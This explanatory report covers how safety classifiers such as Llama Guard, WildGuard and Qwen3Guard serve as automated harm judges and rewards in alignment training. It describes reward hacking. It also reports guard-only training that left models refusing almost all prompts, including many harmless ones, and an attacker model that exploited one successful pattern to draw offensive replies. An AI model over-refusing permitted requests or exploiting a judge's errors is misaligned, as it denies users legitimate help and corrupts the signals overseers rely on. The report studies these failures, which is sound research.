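# Safety classifiers as automated harm judges in alignment training

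## Background: what human labels do in alignment training

A safety classifier is a language model trained to read a conversation with an AI system and label it safe or unsafe under a written content policy. Companies first wanted such models as guardrails. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's classifier of the same name as a screen for users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Developers have since also used the verdicts in alignment training, the stage at which they shape how a language model behaves towards people. A verdict can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, determine which examples enter a training set, or determine which model won when one attacks another. Human labellers used to do these jobs.

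### The standard pipeline

Pretraining produces a model that continues any text it is given. The usual way to turn it into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most current versions of RLHF derive from the method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The developers hired about 40 contractors, who supplied examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

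Writing good answers is slow, and choosing between answers is quicker. So for about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, which is a lot of information from one sitting. The developers then fitted a reward model to the comparisons: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The fit follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired contests from 1952:

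P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

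In the last step, the model being trained (the "trained model" in this report) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person takes part in this step, and the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for it had no human labels.

The danger is that the reward model only approximates what labellers want. If the algorithm pushes hard enough, it will find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore charge the trained model for drifting away from its starting point. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the compact form, in which a frozen copy of the earlier model serves as the reference:

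maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios over responses that the trained model writes. A response that has become ten times more probable contributes about 2.3. Identical models have a divergence of zero. The penalty is largest where the trained model favours text that the reference would almost never produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists repetition, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters as examples of such text when optimisation goes wrong.

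The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. Lambert also derives the best model under the formula. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. With β at 0.1, a response that earns 0.2 more than its rival has its odds against that rival multiplied by about 7.4, whether it deserved the extra 0.2 or got it by mistake. So the KL penalty limits how far an error in the reward can move the model, but it doesn't correct the error.

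*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which teams revise the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Each revision may require new labels.

### Labelling harm

Early in the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. They prioritized helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

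In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The core dataset holds 42,000 of these comparisons, alongside 44,000 for helpfulness. The researchers mostly let workers judge intuitively what counted as harmful. They later checked a sample of both kinds of comparison and agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

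*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports a further problem with these labels. The workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Automated judges are usually evaluated against human labels, but these labels were noisy and biased toward evasive answers.

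### What the labels cost

Published prices for human labels vary by a factor of a hundred, mainly because the tasks differ. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid $416 for human hate-speech labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, or about 8 cents each. Comparing two full chatbot responses takes longer and costs more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30. Lambert gives $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with under a cent for the same judgement from a frontier model. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28.

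Time is the harder constraint. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and finished 2,000 to 3,000 a week. The effort took about nine months. Buying labels from a vendor also takes time. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with smaller contracts costing around $500,000, and says much of the early data is likely to be discarded.

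The work can also harm the people who do it. *Locating Risk* (2025) collects studies of annotators, content moderators and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its failures) that document secondary trauma, burnout, changes in belief and post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers also have to produce the disturbing material themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how they role-play with the model until it generates something disturbing, write down how harmful it could be, and start again. There is little good data on how common or severe the harm to these workers is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red-teamers, and *AURA* (2024) notes that researchers have had to draw inferences from the experience of journalists and emergency dispatchers.

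A classifier reduces this exposure but does not end it, because people still have to label the classifier's training data. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team annotated 13,997 prompts and responses. Automation also leaves some complaints about labeling unresolved. Participants in a workshop reported in *Queering the Audits* (2026) objected that a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" oversimplifies material whose meaning depends on culture. This objection also applies to a classifier that outputs only those two labels.

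### Why online training cannot wait

In online training, the model learns from responses it has just written. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. Each step samples 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, so a run of 300 steps produces 76,800 new responses, all of which need a score.

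Human scores for one run would cost about $6,400 at 8 cents each, or about $100,000 at $1.30 each. Collecting them would take 26 to 38 weeks at the *Skywork-Reward-V2* pace. Lee and colleagues paid $1.60 to $2.20 per run for verdicts from Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability and no text. The human figures are rough because they are based on prices and speeds from other tasks, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

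Hiring more people would help only up to a point, because the training steps run in sequence. The responses for step 51 don't exist until the model has learned from step 50. Even a crew that labeled each batch of 256 in an hour would need to work around the clock for twelve and a half days to finish a single run.

RLHF gets around this with the reward model, which replaces the labellers during the run. Bai and colleagues point out in *Constitutional AI* that the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from a model, with human oversight one step removed. People are still needed to keep the reward model up to date. Lambert explains that preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models, because different models write differently. In their earlier work, Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for five weeks with new human comparisons. That online dataset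 contains 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data, so the harm labels were not updated as the model changed. A change of content policy is a worse problem because it can make existing labels wrong as well as outdated.

### How machines took over the labelling

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) describes an early project that used a harm classifier's output as a reward to train an attacker, a language model that writes questions meant to make a chatbot say offensive things. The chatbot, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answered the questions, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

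The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and a KL penalty to keep the questions varied. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to repeat one successful pattern, such as asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

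*Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaced human harm labels with a language model's judgements to train a model to be harmless. Bai and colleagues showed a language model two responses to a harmful prompt, along with one of 16 written principles, and asked which response was better. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, none of them labelled by humans. They kept human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on both kinds of data, and ran reinforcement learning as before. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One attraction was that developers could change the objective quickly by rewriting the principles and rerunning the labelling.

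Llama Guard followed a year later. It used prompts from Anthropic's human red-teaming data, which had also supplied some of the prompts for *Constitutional AI*. Its weights were public, so anyone could run a harm judge locally without paying for access.

### Four kinds of judge

These projects used different instruments, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed, and the assistant says it can't help with break-ins but then explains how to pick that type of lock.

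A **safety classifier** such as Llama Guard is trained specifically to check an exchange against a content policy. If it finds a violation, it returns "unsafe" and may add a category such as criminal planning. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a finer-grained score.

A **prompted general model** can do the same job without special training. The developer writes a prompt that describes the harm to look for and asks for a verdict, as Bai and colleagues did with their principles. Developers can easily change the judge by editing the prompt, so two studies using the same model may have used quite different judges. In this report, "harm judge" covers both safety classifiers and prompted models.

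A **reward model trained on preferences** might give the shed answer a score of 0.7. This means labellers would probably prefer it to a response scoring 0.2, but they might prefer it for being clear and thorough, so the score alone doesn't show whether the answer is harmful. Bai and colleagues found in their RLHF experiments that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Reward models can also resemble classifiers, because, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, developers train some of them on good-or-bad labels, and these return a number between 0 and 1.

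A **refusal detector** checks only whether the response declines the request. It could easily mislabel the shed answer, which opens with a refusal. It is suited to measuring over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, but is a poor substitute for a harm judge. Lee and colleagues had Jev judge harm and refusal separately. In some runs they used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, instead of Jev for some or all of the harm verdicts. They still used Jev to judge refusal in those runs, because gpt-4o-mini was right on only 27% to 37% of the refusal cases where Jev was unsure.

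### Counting a judge's errors

A harm judge can fail in two ways. It can pass a harmful response, which is a missed harm (a false negative), or it can flag a harmless one, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Take an invented test set of 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful:

| | Judge says unsafe | Judge says safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 caught | 20 missed harms |
| Harmless (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 correctly passed |

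*Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low whenever either one is low. Here it is 0.71. Accuracy is 93.5%, but that makes the judge look better than it is, because a judge that called everything safe would score 90%.

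Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, and safety training is supposed to make them rarer. If only 10 responses in 1,000 are harmful after training, the same judge, with the same error rates, catches 8 of them and raises about 50 false alarms. Its precision falls from 64% to 14%. A precision figure from a balanced test set can therefore be misleading late in a run, when most alarms may be false.

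All these numbers are calculated at a fixed threshold, the probability above which the judge labels a response unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, as Perez and colleagues pointed out for their classifier. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not measure calibration, such as whether responses given a 90% probability of harm are harmful nine times in ten.

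*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that draw a response the judge labels harmful. It is a measure of the trained model, but the judge's mistakes affect it. If all 1,000 responses in the table had been replies to attacks, the measured rate would be 12.5% and the true rate 10%. On 300 requests from the HarmBench test set, Lee and colleagues measured a rate of 0.287 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before their training, or about 86 responses judged harmful. For their HarmBench results, they used the benchmark's own classifier, which was not part of the reward.

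## How a safety classifier is built and reaches a verdict

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. Existing moderation tools for online posts each enforced one fixed policy, and none distinguished a user's request from an assistant's answer. Later classifiers have changed almost every part of Llama Guard's design, but most are easiest to understand as variations on it.

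### The input

Llama Guard receives one block of text with four parts. The first part is the task type, an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The same model does both checks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

The content policy comes next. It is a numbered list of categories, each with a description of what it forbids. The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some descriptions are stricter than a reader might expect. For example, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

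The conversation follows and can run to several turns. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, tells developers to leave out the assistant's reply when they check a user's message, and to include the user's message as context when they check a reply. The last part specifies the output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

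### From input to score

In a harmless example from Meta, a user asks what colour an apple is, and the assistant answers that it's red. The user then asks about the sky, and the assistant answers that it's blue. To check the last answer, the developer sets the role to "Agent" (Meta's word for the assistant), pastes in the category list and the conversation, and asks for an assessment of only the final Agent message. The classifier outputs one word, "safe".

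A number lies behind that word. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before writing it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama Guard, and training pushes almost all the probability onto these two. The harm score is therefore roughly:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

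In an invented example, the answer about the sky gets raw scores of 9 for "safe" and 4 for "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.7%. With scores of 9 and 8, "safe" would still be more likely, but the probability of "unsafe" would be 27%, and a threshold of 20% would flag the message. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for a later version, describes the same method of reading the first token's probability and applying a threshold. The category codes come after the first token, so they can't affect the score. To get a separate score for each category, a developer can run the model once per category, with only that category in the policy.

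Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant who suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the classifier checks the user's message, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when it checks the assistant's reply. A single verdict on the whole exchange would not show which message was unsafe. This matters in alignment training, which usually aims to change the assistant's responses.

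### Training it to follow the policy

Inan and colleagues took only the opening messages from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations for their training data. An internal Llama model wrote new responses to them, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labeled the prompt and the response in each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

About half of the 13,997 pairs were safe, and the rest were spread unevenly across harm categories. The red team assigned 3,915 prompts to criminal planning and only 89 to suicide and self-harm. The researchers held out a random quarter of the data for testing, which left around 67 self-harm prompts for training. Training took 500 steps, or about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

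A model that always saw the same six categories could learn to ignore the policy and memorise which kinds of message are labelled "unsafe". To prevent this, the researchers varied the policy between examples. Sometimes they deleted random categories that the conversation did not violate and kept the label. At other times they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". If criminal planning is missing from the policy, the advice to steal a tiger is labelled "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model had to look up what each code meant.

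"Safe" therefore means only that a message breaks none of the listed rules. A developer who uses the verdict in training needs to read the list, because the classifier should ignore any harm that the list leaves out.

### Llama Guard 3 and 4

Meta more than doubled the number of categories with Llama Guard 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the classifier on 13 hazard categories from a published taxonomy and added a fourteenth for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let an assistant run programs. The new categories include defamation, elections, privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice. The main model has 8 billion parameters and covers eight languages. Meta also made a 1-billion-parameter version for small devices and an 11-billion-parameter version that accepts images.

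Llama Guard 4 is a 2025 model with 12 billion parameters that handles both text and images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, according to DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, which reproduces Meta's model card. Each expert layer in Scout has one shared block, which processes every token, and sixteen specialised blocks, which process only the tokens sent to them. Meta deleted the specialised blocks, kept the shared one, and trained the smaller model on the Llama Guard 3 data plus new multilingual and multi-image examples. Human experts wrote some of the multilingual data, and the rest was translated from English.

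The longer policy covers some things that many people wouldn't call harmful. Its specialized advice category forbids any specialized medical, legal or financial advice, so a correct and useful answer about a drug dose can count as unsafe. According to the model card, the defamation, intellectual property and elections categories may require up-to-date knowledge. A classifier without access to current information can't check whether a polling date is right.

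Meta still calls Llama Guard 4 its latest safeguard model, and *TRACE* (August 2026), a benchmark paper, lists no newer one in the series.

### Labels beyond safe and unsafe

Llama Guard has no label for refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a program. One assistant explains how, and another says it can't give instructions for violence. Both responses are harmless, so a harm label can't distinguish the useful answer from the over-refusal.

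WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, therefore returns three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It does not return a harm category. Under their guidelines, WildGuard's human annotators count answers like the locked-shed one, called "refusal then compliance", as compliance.

Alibaba's Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that comes in three sizes of up to 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its output includes a category and, for responses, a line indicating whether the response is a refusal. It also has a label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. Developers can treat this label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

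The choice between strict and loose mode can greatly affect how many harmless requests are flagged. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter version on 1,716 harmless requests. Strict mode flagged 503 and loose mode flagged 101.

The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial content from either human annotators or language models, so it assigned the "controversial" label automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one more tolerant than the other. Both then labelled the second half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the models disagreed. It repeated the process with the halves swapped. The label therefore records disagreement between two models, which may not match what people would argue about.

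Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, which assesses a response token by token as the assistant writes it. The other classifiers described so far check a finished message.

### Rules supplied at run time

Changing the rules of most older classifiers means collecting new labels and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that avoid this by taking a written policy along with the content to be judged. They return a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. Developers can write any policy they like, such as a gaming forum's rule against posts about cheating. The models were still in use in 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied prewritten policies for them.

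OpenAI says that traditional classifiers are not given the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. Llama Guard is an exception because it is given the policy. Inan and colleagues report success with new policies written into the prompt, and Meta still invites developers to rewrite the categories. But *TRACE* lists every Llama Guard model as not supporting custom categories. The disagreement is probably about how well the feature works. Deleting categories during training teaches the model to disregard missing rules, but the training data contained no rules from outside the original six categories.

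*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that classifiers need dedicated training for new rules. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, replaces the list of categories with one question, such as whether the content promotes violence. It answers "yes" or "no", and the score comes from the same formula as before, with these words in place of "unsafe" and "safe".

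Mistral trained the classifier on pairs whose correct labels depend on the question as well as the text. For example, if the question is about deliberate physical harm, the correct label for a text about a kidnapping can be "no", even though the text is harmful. A version trained only on public datasets caught 46% of violations in categories that differed from those in training. Adding generated pairs of this kind raised the figure to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. The same language models generated both the added pairs and this test, so the improvement may be overstated.

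Some designs combine fixed and custom rules. The prompt template in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a fixed list of categories and an optional space for further rules. But adding a policy to the input doesn't work with every classifier. *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on user-defined policies, notes that Qwen3Guard keeps using its own categories even when its input includes a new policy.

A classifier can also write out its reasoning without reading a policy at run time. The models in *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) do this before giving the same three labels as WildGuard. The researchers first trained the models to imitate written reasoning. They then sampled several answers to each training example and kept the examples that had both right and wrong answers. They trained on these with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected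 one, and gave more weight to examples with more wrong answers.

Written reasoning lets a developer see how a classifier reached its verdict, but it takes time to generate. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard wrote 1,758 tokens per item on average at its highest effort setting, compared with 12 for Qwen3Guard and one for Shieldstral.

Reasoning also makes the score less informative. Ovalle and colleagues calculated the score as the probability of the "violation" tokens divided by the total probability of all the verdict tokens. The scores of reasoning models clustered near 0 and 1, probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes its verdict. A harmless message that the model wrongly flags can then score almost as high as a dangerous one, so moving the threshold does little to separate them.

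By contrast, the researchers' own classifier, Iris Content Guard, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, calculates 14 scores, one per harm category, directly from the model's internal state at the end of the message. It reads no policy and writes no text. The researchers started with a 32-layer language model and tested how well a simple classifier could detect violations from the activity in each layer. Layer 18 worked better than the last layer, so they removed every layer after 18. The resulting classifier is fast and gives well-spread scores, but its policy is built in during training, so a developer can't change it by editing a prompt.

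### Where the labels come from

Human labellers have a much smaller direct role in most of these classifiers than they had in Llama Guard.

| Classifier | Training examples | Main source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13,997, including the test quarter | Meta's red team |
| WildGuard | 86,759 | GPT-4 for responses; mixed sources for prompts |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | Votes among several Qwen models |
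| GuardReasoner | 127,544 | Four existing datasets, with reasoning by GPT-4o |
| Shieldstral | 54.1 million | Existing datasets checked by a language model, plus generated examples |
| Iris Content Guard | 167,339 | A jury of language models and a larger teacher model |

The counts are not directly comparable. Shieldstral's total is so large partly because the same text appears many times with different questions.

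For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team had language models write many of the prompts. Some were matched pairs, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Chat models rarely write unsafe responses, so the team got these from a model without safety training. Several Qwen models then labelled the data by vote, with a small set of human-labelled examples as a reference. The voted labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on human-annotated validation data, but a 5% error rate would still mean about 60,000 wrong labels. The team later used another Qwen model to correct some of the remaining errors.

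People write the policy and label a small reference set, models extend those labels to a million examples, and Qwen3Guard learns from those examples. A model trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts is therefore at least one step further from human labellers than a model trained by ordinary RLHF.

Other teams had people audit a sample of the machine labels. In Rao and colleagues' audit of 500 items, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of prompt-harm labels, 95% of refusal labels and 82% of response-harm labels. Ovalle and colleagues compared their jury with three human annotators on almost 7,000 items and found 88% agreement on requests and 83% on responses. In both audits, the machine labels were least reliable on response harm, the verdict that alignment training most often needs.

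People also find this judgement hard. Rao and colleagues measured agreement among the three annotators who labelled WildGuard's test set using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. Some of the mismatch between GPT-4 and the human majority probably comes from cases with no clear answer.

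Errors can also pass from one classifier to the next. WildGuard's training data makes up 68% of GuardReasoner's. GuardReasoner describes its source datasets as mainly human-annotated, but GPT-4 labelled the responses in WildGuard's data. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each label and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. If the original label was wrong, GuardReasoner was trained on reasoning that supported the wrong answer.

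Calvi and colleagues automatically cleaned public data by removing examples whose labels disagreed with a language model's classification. This catches careless mistakes, but it also discards examples that the human annotator labeled correctly and the model got wrong, and a new classifier could learn a lot from those.

Expert labels are valuable even for classifiers that read their rules at run time. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard's approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded during training for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers consider building one for more complex risks.

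## Turning verdicts into a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each response. A safety classifier outputs a label and a probability, so the developer has to choose a formula to convert these into a reward. Most problems come from what the formula leaves out, because training favours any response that scores well, whether or not it is useful.

### Three basic formulas

Let p be the probability of harm that the judge gives a response. Common choices are:

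yes/no reward = 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0

probability reward = 1 − p

tiered reward = for example, 1 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial", 0 for "unsafe"

Suppose three responses have harm probabilities of 2%, 45% and 55%. The yes/no reward gives them 1, 1 and 0. The first two get the same score despite the large difference between them, while the last two get opposite scores despite being close. The probability reward gives 0.98, 0.55 and 0.45, which keeps both the order and the distances. Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model with each reward and found that the yes/no version moved harm into responses that Jev wrongly rated as safe with high confidence.

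A tiered reward needs a judge with more than two labels, such as Qwen3Guard, and the developer has to choose the reward for the middle label, "controversial". At 0.5, two controversial answers get the same total reward as one safe answer and one unsafe one. The classifier's labels don't show whether that value is right. Rule Based Rewards, an OpenAI method, builds a finer scale from a language model's grades on several separate rules.

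### Why refusing everything scores best

All three formulas have a maximum of 1, and a plain refusal earns 1 or very nearly 1 on any prompt. So a model that refuses everything gets about the highest average reward possible, and a helpful model can at best match it.

In practice, a helpful model will usually score lower than one that refuses, because judges raise false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of helpful answers to harmless questions and never flags a refusal. Under the yes/no reward, helpful answers average 0.97 and refusals average 1. The probability reward also favours refusal if a typical helpful answer scores 0.96 and a refusal 0.99. The KL penalty only weakly limits the drift towards refusal. With β at 0.01, the odds of refusing rather than answering rise by a factor of e^3, or about 20, under Lambert's formula for the best model.

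Whether a real training run gets that far depends on the model and the prompts. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, tested a reward for models that will run behind a filter. The filter blocks any response with a harm probability of 0.5 or more, and its mistakes cluster around that threshold. They therefore rewarded distance from the threshold in either direction:

reward = helpfulness score + |p − 0.5|

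The second term scores a blatantly harmful response as highly as a clearly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will catch it, so the formula only makes sense for a model with a filter. A refusal also scores close to the maximum on this term.

Ball and Haupt then dropped the helpfulness score and trained on the verdicts of Llama Guard 2 alone. GPT-4.1 scored the models' helpfulness on harmless prompts, and the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed as helpful or improved slightly. These runs were short, with a single pass through 7,880 prompts, 3,000 of them ordinary instructions. Rewarding harmlessness alone allows a model to become useless, but one pass may be too little training for this to happen to a capable model.

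### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the clearest demonstration. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first, on harmful requests from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Some requests were stated openly and others were disguised. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. It then trained the model using Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a close relative of GRPO, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as the judge.

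The *guard-only* reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the thinking and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" counted as not safe.

The *hybrid* reward added a helpfulness score, h, from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

reward = min(−10, h) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe

reward = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal

reward = h otherwise

The "min" caps the reward. For the user who wants to get into a neighbour's locked shed, clear instructions for picking the lock might have a helpfulness score h of 3, but the reward is −10. A flat refusal with an h of 1 gets −5. An answer with an h of 2 that suggests ways to reach the neighbour and borrow the key gets a reward of 2. The helpfulness scores in this example are invented.

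This formula penalises refusals even though every training prompt was harmful. To score well, the model therefore has to answer harmful requests with something safe and useful rather than learn which ones to refuse.

The team tested the trained models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. Because the models might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors, the team measured safety with two other judges, WildGuard and the much larger general model Qwen3-235B. All figures are percentages.

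| | Direct: original | Direct: guard-only | Direct: hybrid | Thinking: original | Thinking: guard-only | Thinking: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (quality of answers) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
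| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The guard-only models are almost perfectly safe because they refuse almost everything in the test. The team doesn't report separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. If the single rate it gives covers all 2,210 prompts, 96.6% is about 2,135 refusals, so the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests.

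Ordinary benchmarks would barely reveal this over-refusal. The same models still do mathematics and programming about as well as before, and their Arena-Hard scores fall by only one or two points. They can't be refusing everything, so they probably learned to refuse whatever resembles a WildJailbreak prompt, including the harmless lookalikes in the test set.

With the hybrid reward, safety as measured by WildGuard rose from about 60% to over 97%, and the model refused slightly less often than the original. Arena-Hard scores also rose, which makes sense because the reward includes helpfulness. But in thinking mode, the GPQA score fell by 4.7 points and the AIME score by 2.1.

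In direct mode, Qwen3-235B judged 13.5% of the hybrid models' responses not safe, about seven times WildGuard's 1.9%. Part of the gap reflects a stricter standard, since Qwen3-235B also rated the original model less safe than WildGuard did. But the two judges agree almost exactly about the guard-only models, whose refusals are easy to classify. The hybrid models engage with harmful requests, and it is harder to tell whether their answers give too much away. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, because a version of it helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. Both measures show a real safety gain, but 97% is the more favorable estimate.

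### Eight responses to one prompt

GRPO never uses a reward directly. It turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how a response compares with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and dividing by it puts every group on the same scale.

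Suppose a model generates eight responses and the judge labels one unsafe. Under the yes/no reward, seven responses earn 1 and one earns 0, so the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.331. Each safe response has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331 = 0.38, and the unsafe one has −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65. The rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude, so if seven responses were unsafe and one safe, the safe one would get +2.65.

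| Group of eight | Seven rewards | Eighth reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the seven | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reward, one unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Yes/no reward, all safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability reward, all safe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0033 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When all eight responses are safe, every reward equals the average, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Software avoids this error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

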